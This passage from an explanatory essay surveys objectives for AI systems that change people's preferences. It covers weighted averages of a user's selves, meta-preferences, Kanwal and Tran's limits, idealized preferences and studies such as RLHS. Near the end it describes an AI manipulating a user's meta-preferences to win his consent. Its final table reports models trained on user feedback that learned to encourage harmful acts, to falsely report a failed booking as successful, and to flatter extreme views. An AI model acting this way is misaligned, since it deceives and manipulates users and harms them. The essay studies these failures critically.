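In 1979 the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the limits of von Weizsäcker's assumptions, emphasizing paternalism and the question of whose perspective should count. Both problems can arise even when preferences don't form a circle. Imagine a feed of political articles graded from 1 (mild) to 5 (extreme), whose readers always like the next grade up slightly more than their current one and still prefer it after they have moved. A reader who starts at grade 1 will reach grade 5 in four steps, each of which seems an improvement at the time. Grade 5 is therefore better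 by von Weizsäcker's test, even if the reader would have been appalled by it at grade 1. Stopping the reader along the way would overrule what they want at that moment, but letting them continue would ignore what they wanted at the start.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examined what he called adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it, as when someone stops wanting what they cannot have. A weighted average of the person's earlier and later preferences would count the resulting contentment at full value unless someone reduced the later self's weight.

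### Ratings that already contain the weights

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that we can separate a person's utilities from the weights they give their other selves. When natural Bob rates the conspiracy content at −100, he may already have considered that a future Bob would enjoy it.

Suppose he has, and gives influenced Bob's feelings one third of the weight. His reported −100 could then combine a local rating of −200 with influenced Bob's 100, and his 10 for inaction could combine a local 65 with influenced Bob's −100. These reports are already global utilities, and they rate each showing as 110 points worse than inaction. If a designer treats them as local and averages them with influenced Bob's ratings, again giving influenced Bob one third of the weight, each showing comes out only about 7 points worse. This counts influenced Bob twice, which raises his actual weight to five ninths.

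Pettigrew's method needs local utilities, so this objection applies more to how designers would measure the inputs than to the average itself. The problem is still serious in practice, because an AI system that infers ratings from what people choose or approve of cannot easily tell how much of a rating reflects concern for a future self. Asking natural Bob to ignore influenced Bob's feelings might help, if he can do it.

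### Ratings that nobody can know in advance

L. A. Paul, Sunstein's co-author, argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they cannot foresee, so they cannot know beforehand what utilities to assign. Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022 and, according to Carroll and colleagues, did not find his approach convincing.

Pettigrew answers the argument from ignorance by treating future utilities as one more uncertainty. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that influenced Bob would gain 200 points or only 20 from each showing. The expected gain is 110, the same size as natural Bob's loss, so the threshold is 0.5. The 200-point possibility affects this result much more than the 20-point one, so a rough guess about an unlikely but enthusiastic future self could decide the case.

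Paul has replied that choosing in this way is not authentic, because people would be relying on evidence about how others changed rather than on their own values. Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, argues that such estimates may not amount to the knowledge that a rational choice requires. An AI company could improve the estimates with records of how thousands of users changed. Authenticity would be a greater concern, though, if the AI used those records to decide for Bob who he should become.

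### Selves that exaggerate

Under real-time reward, the two Bobs could raise their numbers against each other indefinitely. The same can happen under any weighted average that gives both selves some weight and accepts whatever numbers they report.

The Zero-One Rule limits the size of the numbers, but it doesn't remove the incentive when there are more than two options. Suppose the AI can also show Bob the documentaries about how reporters check rumours, and that only the preferences of natural Bob and influenced Bob count, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55.

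| Rating after rescaling | Nothing | Conspiracy content | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
| Influenced Bob, honest | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average with honest ratings | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average if influenced Bob rates the documentary 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The documentary wins if both are honest. By pretending to dislike it as much as inaction, influenced Bob gets the conspiracy content.

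Two selves of one person can't really bargain like this, since they don't exist at the same time. But someone who expects to change can exaggerate her current preferences to control what happens later. Alice, for example, might tell her assistant that a single burger would devastate her. Her future self can't report its ratings yet, so somebody has to estimate them, and a company that profits from the content has a reason to overestimate them.

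### Selves compared with other people

If we treat a person's earlier and later selves as members of a group, we need to ask how far the comparison holds. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) studies AI systems that serve several people whose values conflict. A single decision may not satisfy everyone, but a series of decisions can satisfy different people at different times. The paper proposes recording at chosen moments how well each person has done so far, then combining all the records into one score.

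Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food so far. The score is the *Nash welfare*, the product of all the counts. A simpler case has two friends and twenty dinners. If one friend chooses the first ten restaurants and the other chooses the next ten, the counts are 10 and 0 after ten dinners and 10 and 10 after twenty, so the product is 0. If they alternate, the counts are 5 and 5 and then 10 and 10, so the product is 2,500. A score based only on the final counts would be the same for both plans.

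This method treats each friend at each counting point as a separate individual. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could instead combine each person's scores over time first, then combine the results across people, which can change the result. Suppose that under one plan, one friend scores 1 and then 9 while the other scores 5 both times, and that under a second plan, both friends score 5 throughout. Multiplying all four scores gives 225 for the first plan and 625 for the second. Averaging each friend's scores and then multiplying the averages gives 25 for both plans, so the result no longer reflects the first friend's bad start.

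Multiplying also avoids the need for a common unit. Dividing one person's numbers by ten lowers every plan's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the method needs a sensible zero, because products of negative ratings are meaningless. We can apply it to Bob by measuring how far each self is above his worst total over the three steps.

| Times the AI shows conspiracy content | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob | Product |
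|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 220 | 200 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 110 | 400 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The best plans show the content once or twice. Sharing like this is fair between two friends with different tastes in food, because both exist whatever the assistant books, and one who misses out tonight can choose next week. In Bob's case, the AI would turn him into a conspiracy theorist for part of the time to be fair to a conspiracy theorist who would not otherwise exist. If Bob changes permanently, nobody can make it up to natural Bob later.

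Carroll and colleagues briefly explored combining a person's earlier and later selves using standard ways of combining different people's welfare, such as adding it up or giving priority to the worst off. They did not expect these to prevent undesirable influence any better than the eight objectives they compared. They also point out that, under earlier methods for groups whose preferences change over time, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions bring people's future preferences into agreement. Klassen and colleagues likewise warn that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI a reason to manipulate people into wanting the same things.

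## Limits based on how people want their preferences to change

Weighted averages, like the earlier objectives, use people's ratings of what happens to them. Natural Bob can give conspiracy content −100, but he can't rate the change in himself. He might be glad to change his political opinions after hearing several sides, but object to reaching the same opinions through a feed he scrolls when tired. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the DR-MDP and suggest letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another. The model could then include people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how one's preferences may change.

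### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought that the ability to evaluate their own desires separates people from other animals. In his view, people have free will when they make the desires they act on match the ones they want to act on.

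The economist David George (2001) used the idea to argue that markets pollute people's preferences. Markets supply what people want but ignore whether they want to want it. If advertising gives someone an urge to gamble that they would pay to get rid of, the casino gains a customer and pays nothing for the unwanted urge, much as a factory may pay nothing for its smoke. George relied on economists' own definition of efficiency, so he did not have to decide which tastes are bad.

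Franklin, Ashton and colleagues later applied the idea to AI in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They distinguish preferences about what to want from preferences about how that change happens. For example, someone may hope to become less anxious but not want a chatbot to use subliminal messages to achieve this. They add that a weak meta-preference, such as a vague wish to like opera, should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, such as not wanting to listen to it.

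*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) uses people's preferences about their own preferences to criticize the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed for recommenders. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, because disliking them seems to mean missing out on a whole cuisine. If a recommender gradually gave this person a taste for mushrooms, their preferences would move away from those a random feed would have produced. The penalty would count against the recommender, even though the person wanted the change. Ashton and Franklin conclude that knowing what caused a change is not enough to tell whether it was welcome.

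### Five limits on what an AI may optimize

Kanwal and Tran propose an AI design based on meta-preferences. The AI estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of events, τ, and tries to increase it. Well-being here includes how well the person's life goes and how far it satisfies their preferences. The AI may choose only policies that respect five limits.

| Meta-preference | Limit |
|---|---|
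| Inner coherence | Σ_t γ^t · D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step |
| Epistemic integrity | E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t), for every belief b that shapes preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | No formula |

In this model, θ_t stands for the person's preferences at step t, excluding their beliefs, and T is the last step. The symbols on the right-hand side of the first three limits (ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max) are tolerances that somebody has to set.

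Franklin and colleagues use "meta-preference" for something a particular person has. Kanwal and Tran use it, unusually, for a rule that designers impose on the AI whether or not the user would agree with it. Such rules limit the AI's influence even on a user who longs for a complete transformation. Kanwal and Tran describe their five meta-preferences as one possible set, chosen partly on empirical grounds.

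### Conflict and regret

Inner coherence concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. For example, a parent might take on more work to support their family and then never see them. D_coh measures how much the layers differ on what to do in situation s_t, and γ, a number up to 1, can reduce the weight of later conflict.

Suppose Alice would choose a burger 90% of the time if she followed only her cravings, and 10% of the time if she followed only her commitment to her health. By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Kanwal and Tran suggest for this purpose, the disagreement is about 0.53 bits per meal, or 5.3 over ten meals if γ is 1. An AI could reduce it to zero by helping her lose the craving, but also by talking her out of caring about her health, so that both layers lead her to choose the burger 90% of the time. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the first, since they write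 of revising practical goals to serve deeper commitments. But their formula measures only the disagreement, so it gives the same score whichever layer changes.

Reflective endorsement limits regret, D_refl, which measures how much the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather some readily available alternative had happened. This turns final reward into a limit, and it has the same weakness. Suppose we measure regret as the gap, in Bob's final ratings, between the best course and the actual one. After three showings of conspiracy content, influenced Bob rates the course 300, the highest rating he could give any course, so his regret is zero. Natural Bob's regret is also zero if the AI does nothing, so the limit permits both courses, however low the tolerance.

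It works better when people come to dislike what happened, as when someone spends an evening on short videos and wishes they hadn't. But Derek, the reluctant poet, could still approve of years he hated if his assistant stopped just before the end. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment. That would catch Derek's case if the period included the bad years.

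### The influence budget

Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move a person from a baseline. If π is the AI's policy, π₀ the baseline policy and d a distance, the gap at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

The designer caps each gap at δ_max and the sum of the gaps at B, the influence budget.

Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracy content, scored from 0 to 100, would stay at 20 without the AI. The designer sets δ_max at 20 and B at 60 for six weeks of use.

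| What the AI does to Bob's interest | Gap in each of the six weeks | Largest gap | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, steady increase | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| Brief spike | 0, 30, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 30 | No, over the cap |
| Gradual rise that levels off | 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 90 | No, over budget |
| Late jump | 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 | 20 | 40 | Yes |

The late jump leaves Bob twice as far from his baseline as the small increase does, but uses a third less of the budget. The sum counts a lasting change again at every later step, so a 20-point change adds 120 to the sum if the AI makes it in the first week and 20 if it makes it in the last. An AI optimized to change Bob's preferences as much as possible within the budget would therefore have an incentive to wait. Measuring Bob's preferences for some time after he stops using the system would reduce this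 incentive.

The cap limits only the distance of change, though Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. The late jump moves Bob 20 points in one week and stays within the cap. A rise of 3 points a week would be much slower but would break the cap in the seventh week if use continued. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the gap changes from one week to the next.

The budget also depends on how much of the product the baseline shares. Kanwal and Tran separate the AI's actions from how a product presents them, such as a menu's layout or a question's wording, because designers and institutions control the presentation. If an evaluator compares two policies in the same app with autoplay on for both, the comparison will exclude much of autoplay's influence.

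### Beliefs and options

Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not make people more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). If Bob gives a false rumour a 10% chance of being true, his error is 0.01. If conspiracy content raises his estimate to 70%, his error becomes 0.49 and the policy fails. If a documentary instead lowers his estimate to 5%, the policy passes.

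Of the five limits, this one best explains why Bob's case seems clear, because it accounts for the content being false, which his table leaves out. Kanwal and Tran restrict the limit to facts and exclude moral disagreement, so it doesn't apply when a feed changes what someone cares about without misinforming them. It also wouldn't apply to an AI companion that made a user dependent on it without lying.

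The formula compares each belief with the same person's belief one step earlier, not with what they would have believed without the AI. If Bob's neighbour persuades him of the rumour while the AI does nothing, Bob's error rises and the AI has broken the limit. Correcting him would satisfy the limit but might break the influence budget. Suppose the neighbour would raise Bob's interest in conspiracy content from 20 to 60, and only keeping it at 20 would stop his error from rising. The AI would have to keep his interest 40 points below his baseline of 60. The budget caps that gap at 20, so no policy would satisfy both limits. Kanwal and Tran don't say which limit should give way.

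Empowerment applies when the AI is unsure what someone wants, or when their wants conflict or keep changing. The less confident the AI is, the more it should preserve the person's ability to shape their own future. Researchers usually measure empowerment by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. For example, a user's choice among four app settings can carry two bits of information about the outcome if each setting leads to a different feed, but none if they all lead to the same one. Kanwal and Tran think counting outcomes in the world is not enough, because a person can have every option available and no longer be able to imagine wanting most of them. They want the measure to include flexibility in beliefs and preferences, but don't say how to calculate it.

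### The values behind the missing numbers

Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and list what they have left unspecified. They acknowledge that each choice involves values as well as facts.

| Choice left open | A judgement it requires |
|---|---|
| The layers | Whether Alice's love of burgers is a passing want or part of who she is |
| The distance | Whether one new obsession is a bigger change than small shifts in many tastes |
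| The tolerances and budget | How much conflict, regret and change is acceptable in return for a better life |
| The baseline | Which other influences on a person count as normal |
| The measure of regret | Which parts of the past a person could reasonably wish had been different |
| The measure of factual error | Whose evidence settles a disputed fact |

Better data would not fill these gaps. A budget of 60 allows the AI to raise Bob's interest by 10 points for six weeks, and a budget of 50 does not. With a perfect forecast of Bob's preferences, the designer could work out what each budget permits, but not which budget is right. The baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran say the appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life, so the same tutor could be within budget in one country and over it in another.

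Writing the choices down is still useful. If a company publishes a budget of 60, critics can dispute the number, whereas the values in a recommender trained on clicks are hard to find. Kanwal and Tran also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a system with little influence, such as a calculator, would be exempt from most of them.

### Preferences nobody may ever have

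Another way to avoid deferring to whatever preferences an AI produces is to ask what someone would want under ideal conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Limiting the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts avoids circularity, because a definition of what is right can't rely on an observer who already knows what is right.

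Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from actual people instead of a generic observer like Firth's. He asks what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He proposed this as the initial goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, not for systems such as news feeds. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

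A harder case is Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition. This case relies on a meta-preference, because the less hateful Fred is the person Fred hopes to become.

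Carroll and colleagues classify this approach as privileged reward, with the idealized person as θ*, and put attempts to correct for people's cognitive biases in the same category. In the idealized versions, though, θ* may be a state that no policy could bring about. Bob will never know everything, so nobody can check an estimate of an all-knowing Bob's ratings by asking him. If the real Bob complains about his feed, its designer can always reply that a wiser Bob would have liked it.

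Yudkowsky recognizes this danger. He uses the term *distance* for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person it belongs to. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a much-improved version of himself incomprehensible. Yudkowsky argues that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting distant volitions and too fond of interfering. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks a superintelligence would need different precautions, but a company that runs a recommender seems much more like the politician.

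Yudkowsky also suggests giving people's distant future selves more power to stop things than to start them. If those selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, that is a reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but not a reason to fill everyone's life with them. Similarly, Bob's idealized self could veto a conspiracy feed but could not fill his feed with unfamiliar opera. Yudkowsky was revising these rules as he wrote, and later in the essay he doubts whether they belong in the initial design.

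Idealization does not replace meta-preferences because, as Franklin and colleagues point out, its usual conditions, such as full information, plenty of time and no pressure, are themselves preferences about how to form preferences. Some people feel that their true wants appear in moments of strong emotion, and they might not accept a calm, fully informed version of themselves as an authority. Yudkowsky tries to allow for this by having the AI extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. The AI would ask whether a person wants a desire to count before extrapolating that person's volition. But programmers still have to give the AI a procedure for answering that first question, and Yudkowsky admits that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones.

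### When the AI changes the standard

Ashton and Franklin raise the most serious objection to their own proposal. A recommender that must respect people's meta-preferences could change those first and then change their other preferences with permission.

Suppose natural Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, and the AI needs his consent before it shows him anything likely to make him one. The AI could first show him articles that praise people as brave for letting their deepest beliefs be shaken. After a month, Bob wants to be that kind of person. The AI then asks whether he would like to see material that may change how he views the world, and he agrees. At each step, the AI respected the meta-preferences Bob had at the time.

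Two of Kanwal and Tran's limits give Bob little protection here, because his layers of preference agree once his ideals have changed, and at the end he endorses everything that happened. Bounded influence and epistemic integrity protect him more reliably, because neither depends on his approval. The change in his ideals uses up some of the budget if the model includes ideals among his preferences and the distance measure gives them enough weight. The conspiracy content still increases his factual errors.

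Asking Bob how he wants his meta-preferences to change doesn't remove the problem, because an AI that can influence one level may be able to influence the next. Agreement between the levels also doesn't show that nothing went wrong, since an AI could end the unwilling addict's conflict either by curing his craving or by making him content with it. Frankfurt's account gives some reason to reject the second outcome, because he thought a person lacks freedom if the agreement is not their own doing.

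Idealized preferences are also vulnerable to AI influence. If the AI works out what Bob would want after reflection by starting from Bob as he is now, changing Bob now can change the answer. If Bob actually reflects with the AI's help, the AI chooses which arguments he hears and in what order. Even honest education can lead the same person to different conclusions, and Yudkowsky expects that a Fred who learned about the world in slightly different ways would design different AIs. He also notices a loop in his own proposal, because the AI is supposed to consult people's future views, but its decisions will be one of the main forces shaping them. He had not worked out how to stop this loop from continuing forever.

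Ashton and Franklin say it is unknown how easily meta-preferences can be changed. They suggest that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since walking past a burger bar changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. PRISM-X found similar stability in people's general statements about how AI should behave. People still endorsed most of their statements two years later, but nobody in the study was trying to change their minds.

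### Protecting the standard

A designer could record someone's meta-preferences before the system can influence them, and then hold the AI to that record. Bob would write on his first day that he does not want to be drawn into conspiracy theories, and the AI would disregard any later enthusiasm for having his beliefs shaken. This blocks the two-stage manipulation, but it locks in the meta-preferences themselves. Someone who wrote at eighteen that nothing should make them question their religion may have good reasons to withdraw the instruction at thirty. Yudkowsky similarly objects that people who want to give an AI a permanent list of moral principles include no way out in case the list is wrong. Letting the person amend the record after a waiting period would be a reasonable compromise, though the AI could use the wait to influence the amendment.

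Another option is for the recommender itself to ask the questions. In Ashton and Franklin's proposal, it predicts how an item would change the user and asks for consent, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about content. It would also show users its estimate of their preferences so that they could correct it. The drawback is that the system writing the question would have a stake in the answer. "Would you like to broaden your horizons?" and "May this app change your politics?" could describe the same recommendation. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which the wording of a question changed people's answers. In one experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates.

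An independent interviewer could ask Bob neutrally worded questions, but his answers could still reflect the year he had spent with the feed. To measure how the feed affected people's meta-preferences, the interviewer would need to compare its users with a randomly assigned group who had not used it, as in the persuasion trials. If the comparison showed that the feed makes people more willing to be changed, that would be a good reason to distrust their consent. It still would not show what Bob would have said if he had not used the feed.

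The AI could also act only on conclusions that a person reaches through several different routes of reflection. This develops Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and leave options open where those wishes depend on decisions nobody has made yet. Bob might consider a proposed change with a friend, with a critic of the AI company, and alone after a month without the feed. If he approves every time, his approval probably doesn't depend on one adviser's choice of arguments. If he approves only when the AI guides him, the AI should not make the change.

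However, somebody has to choose the routes, and a company could choose ones that lead where it wants. Three chatbots built on the same language model would be a poor substitute for three advisers. Requiring every route to agree also has the same problem as ParetoUD, because one unusual route can block a change that all the others support. Yudkowsky's proposal is less strict, and requires more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent a bad one.

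The routes also need different starting points. If they all start from Bob after a year of the feed, they may agree only because the feed has changed him so thoroughly. Some could start from what he wrote before he joined. But if he has since grown wiser for reasons unrelated to the feed, using those routes would hold him to opinions he was right to abandon.

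## How rival objectives are tested against one another

Scores of an AI's influence differ in which observations they use, which baseline they compare against and whose preferences they use as the standard for judgment. The first five rows of the table are measures, and the rest are objectives or limits.

| Measure or objective | What it observes | Baseline | Whose preferences judge | What it cannot detect |
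|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from safe preferences | Preferences inferred from users' picks | Initial preferences, or those after a random feed | Nobody's, unless a designer optimizes it | Whether a change was good |
| Algorithmic amplification | Content shown to users | Usually a chronological feed | Nobody's | Any change in the users |
| Average attitude shift | Survey answers | A randomly assigned control group | Nobody's | Opposite changes that cancel out |
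| Stability of repeated answers | Answers to one question at different times | The person's own most common answer | Nobody's | Why an answer changed |
| Gap between wanting and liking | Ratings of enjoyment and attachment | People using another version of the AI | Nobody's | Whether the gap does harm |
| Real-time reward | Ratings of every step | None | The person at that step | That the AI has made the person easier to please |
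| Final reward | Ratings of every step | None | The person at the end | Objections the person no longer holds |
| Initial reward | Ratings of every step | None | The person at the start | Later unhappiness, or a good change of mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | Ratings of every step | Inaction | The person as they would have been | Unhappiness that only the changed person feels |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ratings of every step | Inaction | The person at that step | Changes that would have been worth making |
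| Myopic reward | Rating of the next step | None | The person at that step | Later costs |
| Privileged reward | Ratings of every step | None | One version, chosen by the designer | A bad choice of version |
| ParetoUD | Ratings by every version the AI could produce | Inaction | Every version, each with a veto | Harm that every version accepts |
| Weighted average | Ratings by earlier and later selves | None | Several selves, according to their weights | Exaggerated ratings |
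| Kanwal and Tran's limits | Preferences, beliefs and regret | A course the designer chooses | The final self for regret, the designer for the tolerances | Harmful influence within the limits |
| Idealized preferences | Estimates of what a wiser person would want | None | That wiser person | Errors in the estimate |

Every objective in the table has a blind spot, listed in the last column, so finding one does not rule an objective out. Researchers need a way to decide which blind spots matter most, and each way of comparing objectives relies on a further standard.

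### Verdicts on small examples

Carroll and colleagues label the policies that result from their five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Anyone can check the calculations behind the examples, but the labels are the researchers' own judgement, which they describe as "a normative call".

Reversing one verdict shows how much depends on these marks. Suppose someone approves of turning Derek into an unhappy poet, which Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable, and thinks leaving him alone was the mistake. The table gives the number of examples, out of five, in which each objective can lead to an undesirable policy. It omits privileged reward, whose results depend on the version the designer picks.

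| Objective | By Carroll and colleagues' marks | With Derek's verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 1 | 2 |
| Final | 2 | 1 |
| Initial | 3 | 2 |
| Natural-shifts | 2 | 1 |
| Constrained real-time | 0 | 1 |
| Myopic | 4 | 3 |
| ParetoUD | 0 | 1 |

After the reversal, every objective fails at least once, and real-time reward does worse than final reward and natural-shifts reward. The ratings and calculations are the same in both columns.

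Verdicts also depend on the story that accompanies the ratings. In another of the five examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does once she is energized. Her ratings and state changes are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energized" in place of "influenced". Yet Carroll and colleagues mark converting Bob as undesirable and nudging Diana as hard to assess.

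An objective that uses only the ratings and the changes of state has to treat Bob and Diana alike. If someone is sure the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such objective will get one of the two cases wrong. The problem may then be what the ratings leave out rather than how the objective combines them.

Some uses of the examples don't depend on a value judgment. For example, Derek's case refutes the claim that initial reward gives an AI no reason to change people, regardless of one's opinion of poetry.

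### Scoring each objective's best policy by the others

Another approach, cross-evaluation, is to find the best policy under each objective and score it by all the others. If Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is three steps, the best policy under each objective is either constant inaction or constant conspiracy content. The table shows how many points each policy falls short of the best available score.

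| Scored by | AI always does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 70 | 0 |
| Final | 270 | 0 |
| Initial | 0 | 330 |
| Natural-shifts | 0 | 330 |
| Constrained real-time | 0 | Not allowed |
| Myopic (first step only) | 0 | 110 |
| Privileged, with natural Bob | 0 | 330 |
| Privileged, with influenced Bob | 600 | 0 |
| ParetoUD | Accepted | Rejected |

Inaction wins by six objectives to three. But initial reward, natural-shifts reward and privileged reward with natural Bob give identical scores here, because natural Bob is the only judge in each. If we count them as one, the result is four to three, and adding two more objectives that defer to later selves could reverse it. The result of a vote therefore depends on which objectives someone chose to include. Adding up the points instead would require a common scale for the two Bobs.

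The result also depends on where Bob starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the objectives pick three different policies.

| Policy | Objectives that pick it | Real-time score | Final score | Initial score | Natural-shifts score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the content | Real-time, final, initial, myopic | 300 | 300 | 300 | −100 |
| Show it once, then stop | Natural-shifts | 10 | −80 | −100 | 120 |
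| Always do nothing | Constrained real-time, ParetoUD | −80 | 30 | −300 | −80 |

A system maximizing natural-shifts reward shows the content once, because Bob would have been a conspiracy theorist at the first step even without the AI. He would have recovered by the second step, so from then on the ratings he would give in his natural state count. Initial reward scored against the content when Bob started in his natural state, but now it gives its highest score to showing the content at every step. To combine the two tables into an overall result, an evaluator would have to know how many users start in each state and decide whether to weight the results by those numbers.

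A policy can also have an unfair advantage in cross-evaluation if the evaluator scores it by the standard it was trained on. In Carroll and colleagues' recommender simulation, the penalized long-horizon system had the best total across three versions of the user, but it had been trained to maximize that total. The unpenalized system scored best when only engagement was counted.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cross-evaluation, with real people, of two versions of a small language model that gives shopping advice. The researchers trained one version on feedback given straight after each conversation, and the other on feedback given in hindsight, after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A larger language model supplied the feedback in both cases. Then 200 people, divided between the two versions, asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the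 service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

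The last row gives −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that met it. In one example, the version trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, while the other version correctly said that none did.

Each of Bob's objectives loses heavily by some rival's standard, but hindsight training lost almost nothing by the standard of immediate feedback. A designer could therefore choose it without deciding whether immediate or hindsight ratings have more authority. However, Liang and colleagues assigned the requirements, so what participants were supposed to want stayed fixed and only their knowledge of the product changed. Their result is good evidence for trusting a later judgement when the person judging knows more and wants the same thing, but Bob, after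 being influenced, wants something different and may know less.

### Dominance and worst-case regret

Some comparisons avoid choosing which version of a person should judge by looking for agreement among all the versions. One policy *dominates* another if every version rates it at least as high and at least one rates it higher. Choosing a dominated policy seems impossible to defend on the person's behalf. Real-time reward leads to this choice when it favors influence even though the person prefers inaction both before and after being influenced.

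Carroll and colleagues also check which objectives always pick unambiguously desirable policies. This standard compares each policy with inaction and gives every version of the person a veto. Only ParetoUD always meets it, but they designed ParetoUD to do so, so its success isn't independent evidence in its favour and won't persuade anyone who doubts the standard.

Dominance also can't rank Bob's two policies, because natural Bob prefers one and influenced Bob prefers the other. Kanwal and Tran conclude from cases like this that demanding robustness to every possible preference makes alignment trivial without a view about which preference changes are good.

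Decision theorists have a tool for cases without dominance. A policy's *regret*, by one version's ratings, is how far it falls short of the best that version could have had:

regret of π for θ = (highest possible total by θ's ratings) − (total for π by θ's ratings)

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies it to Bob over three steps and also shows the lower of the two Bobs' totals.

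| Times the AI shows the content | Natural Bob's regret | Influenced Bob's regret | Larger regret | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 | −300 |
| 1 | 110 | 400 | 400 | −100 |
| 2 | 220 | 200 | 220 | −190 |
| 3 | 330 | 0 | 330 | −300 |

If the AI can only choose between constant inaction and constant conspiracy content, minimax regret picks the content, because natural Bob's loss of 330 is smaller than influenced Bob's loss of 600. If the AI can also mix the two, minimax regret has it show the content twice, while a rule that maximizes the lowest total has it show the content once. Both rules guard against the worst case, but minimax regret measures it by loss and the other rule by total.

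Minimax regret, like a weighted average, compares the two Bobs' ratings. If we halve influenced Bob's ratings, his regret from inaction falls to 300, and inaction beats constant content. Inaction wins whenever we scale his ratings to less than 55% of their original values. Under the Zero-One Rule, both regrets are 1 and the two policies tie.

Minimax regret also requires a list of the selves whose regret counts. If it counts only those who would exist under each policy, as Pettigrew's average does, inaction has zero regret and minimax regret selects it on any scale. The rule therefore depends on prior choices about which of Bob's selves to include and how to compare them, so it is not a neutral form of caution.

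### Training models on user feedback

Calculations about Bob assume that an AI finds the best policy under its objective, but experiments can show what a model learns in practice. A 2024 study by Williams and Carroll used small models that are now far behind the best, but its design remains useful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training. The model held conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process for several rounds.

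They built four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points in total.

| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Apparent success | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
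| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

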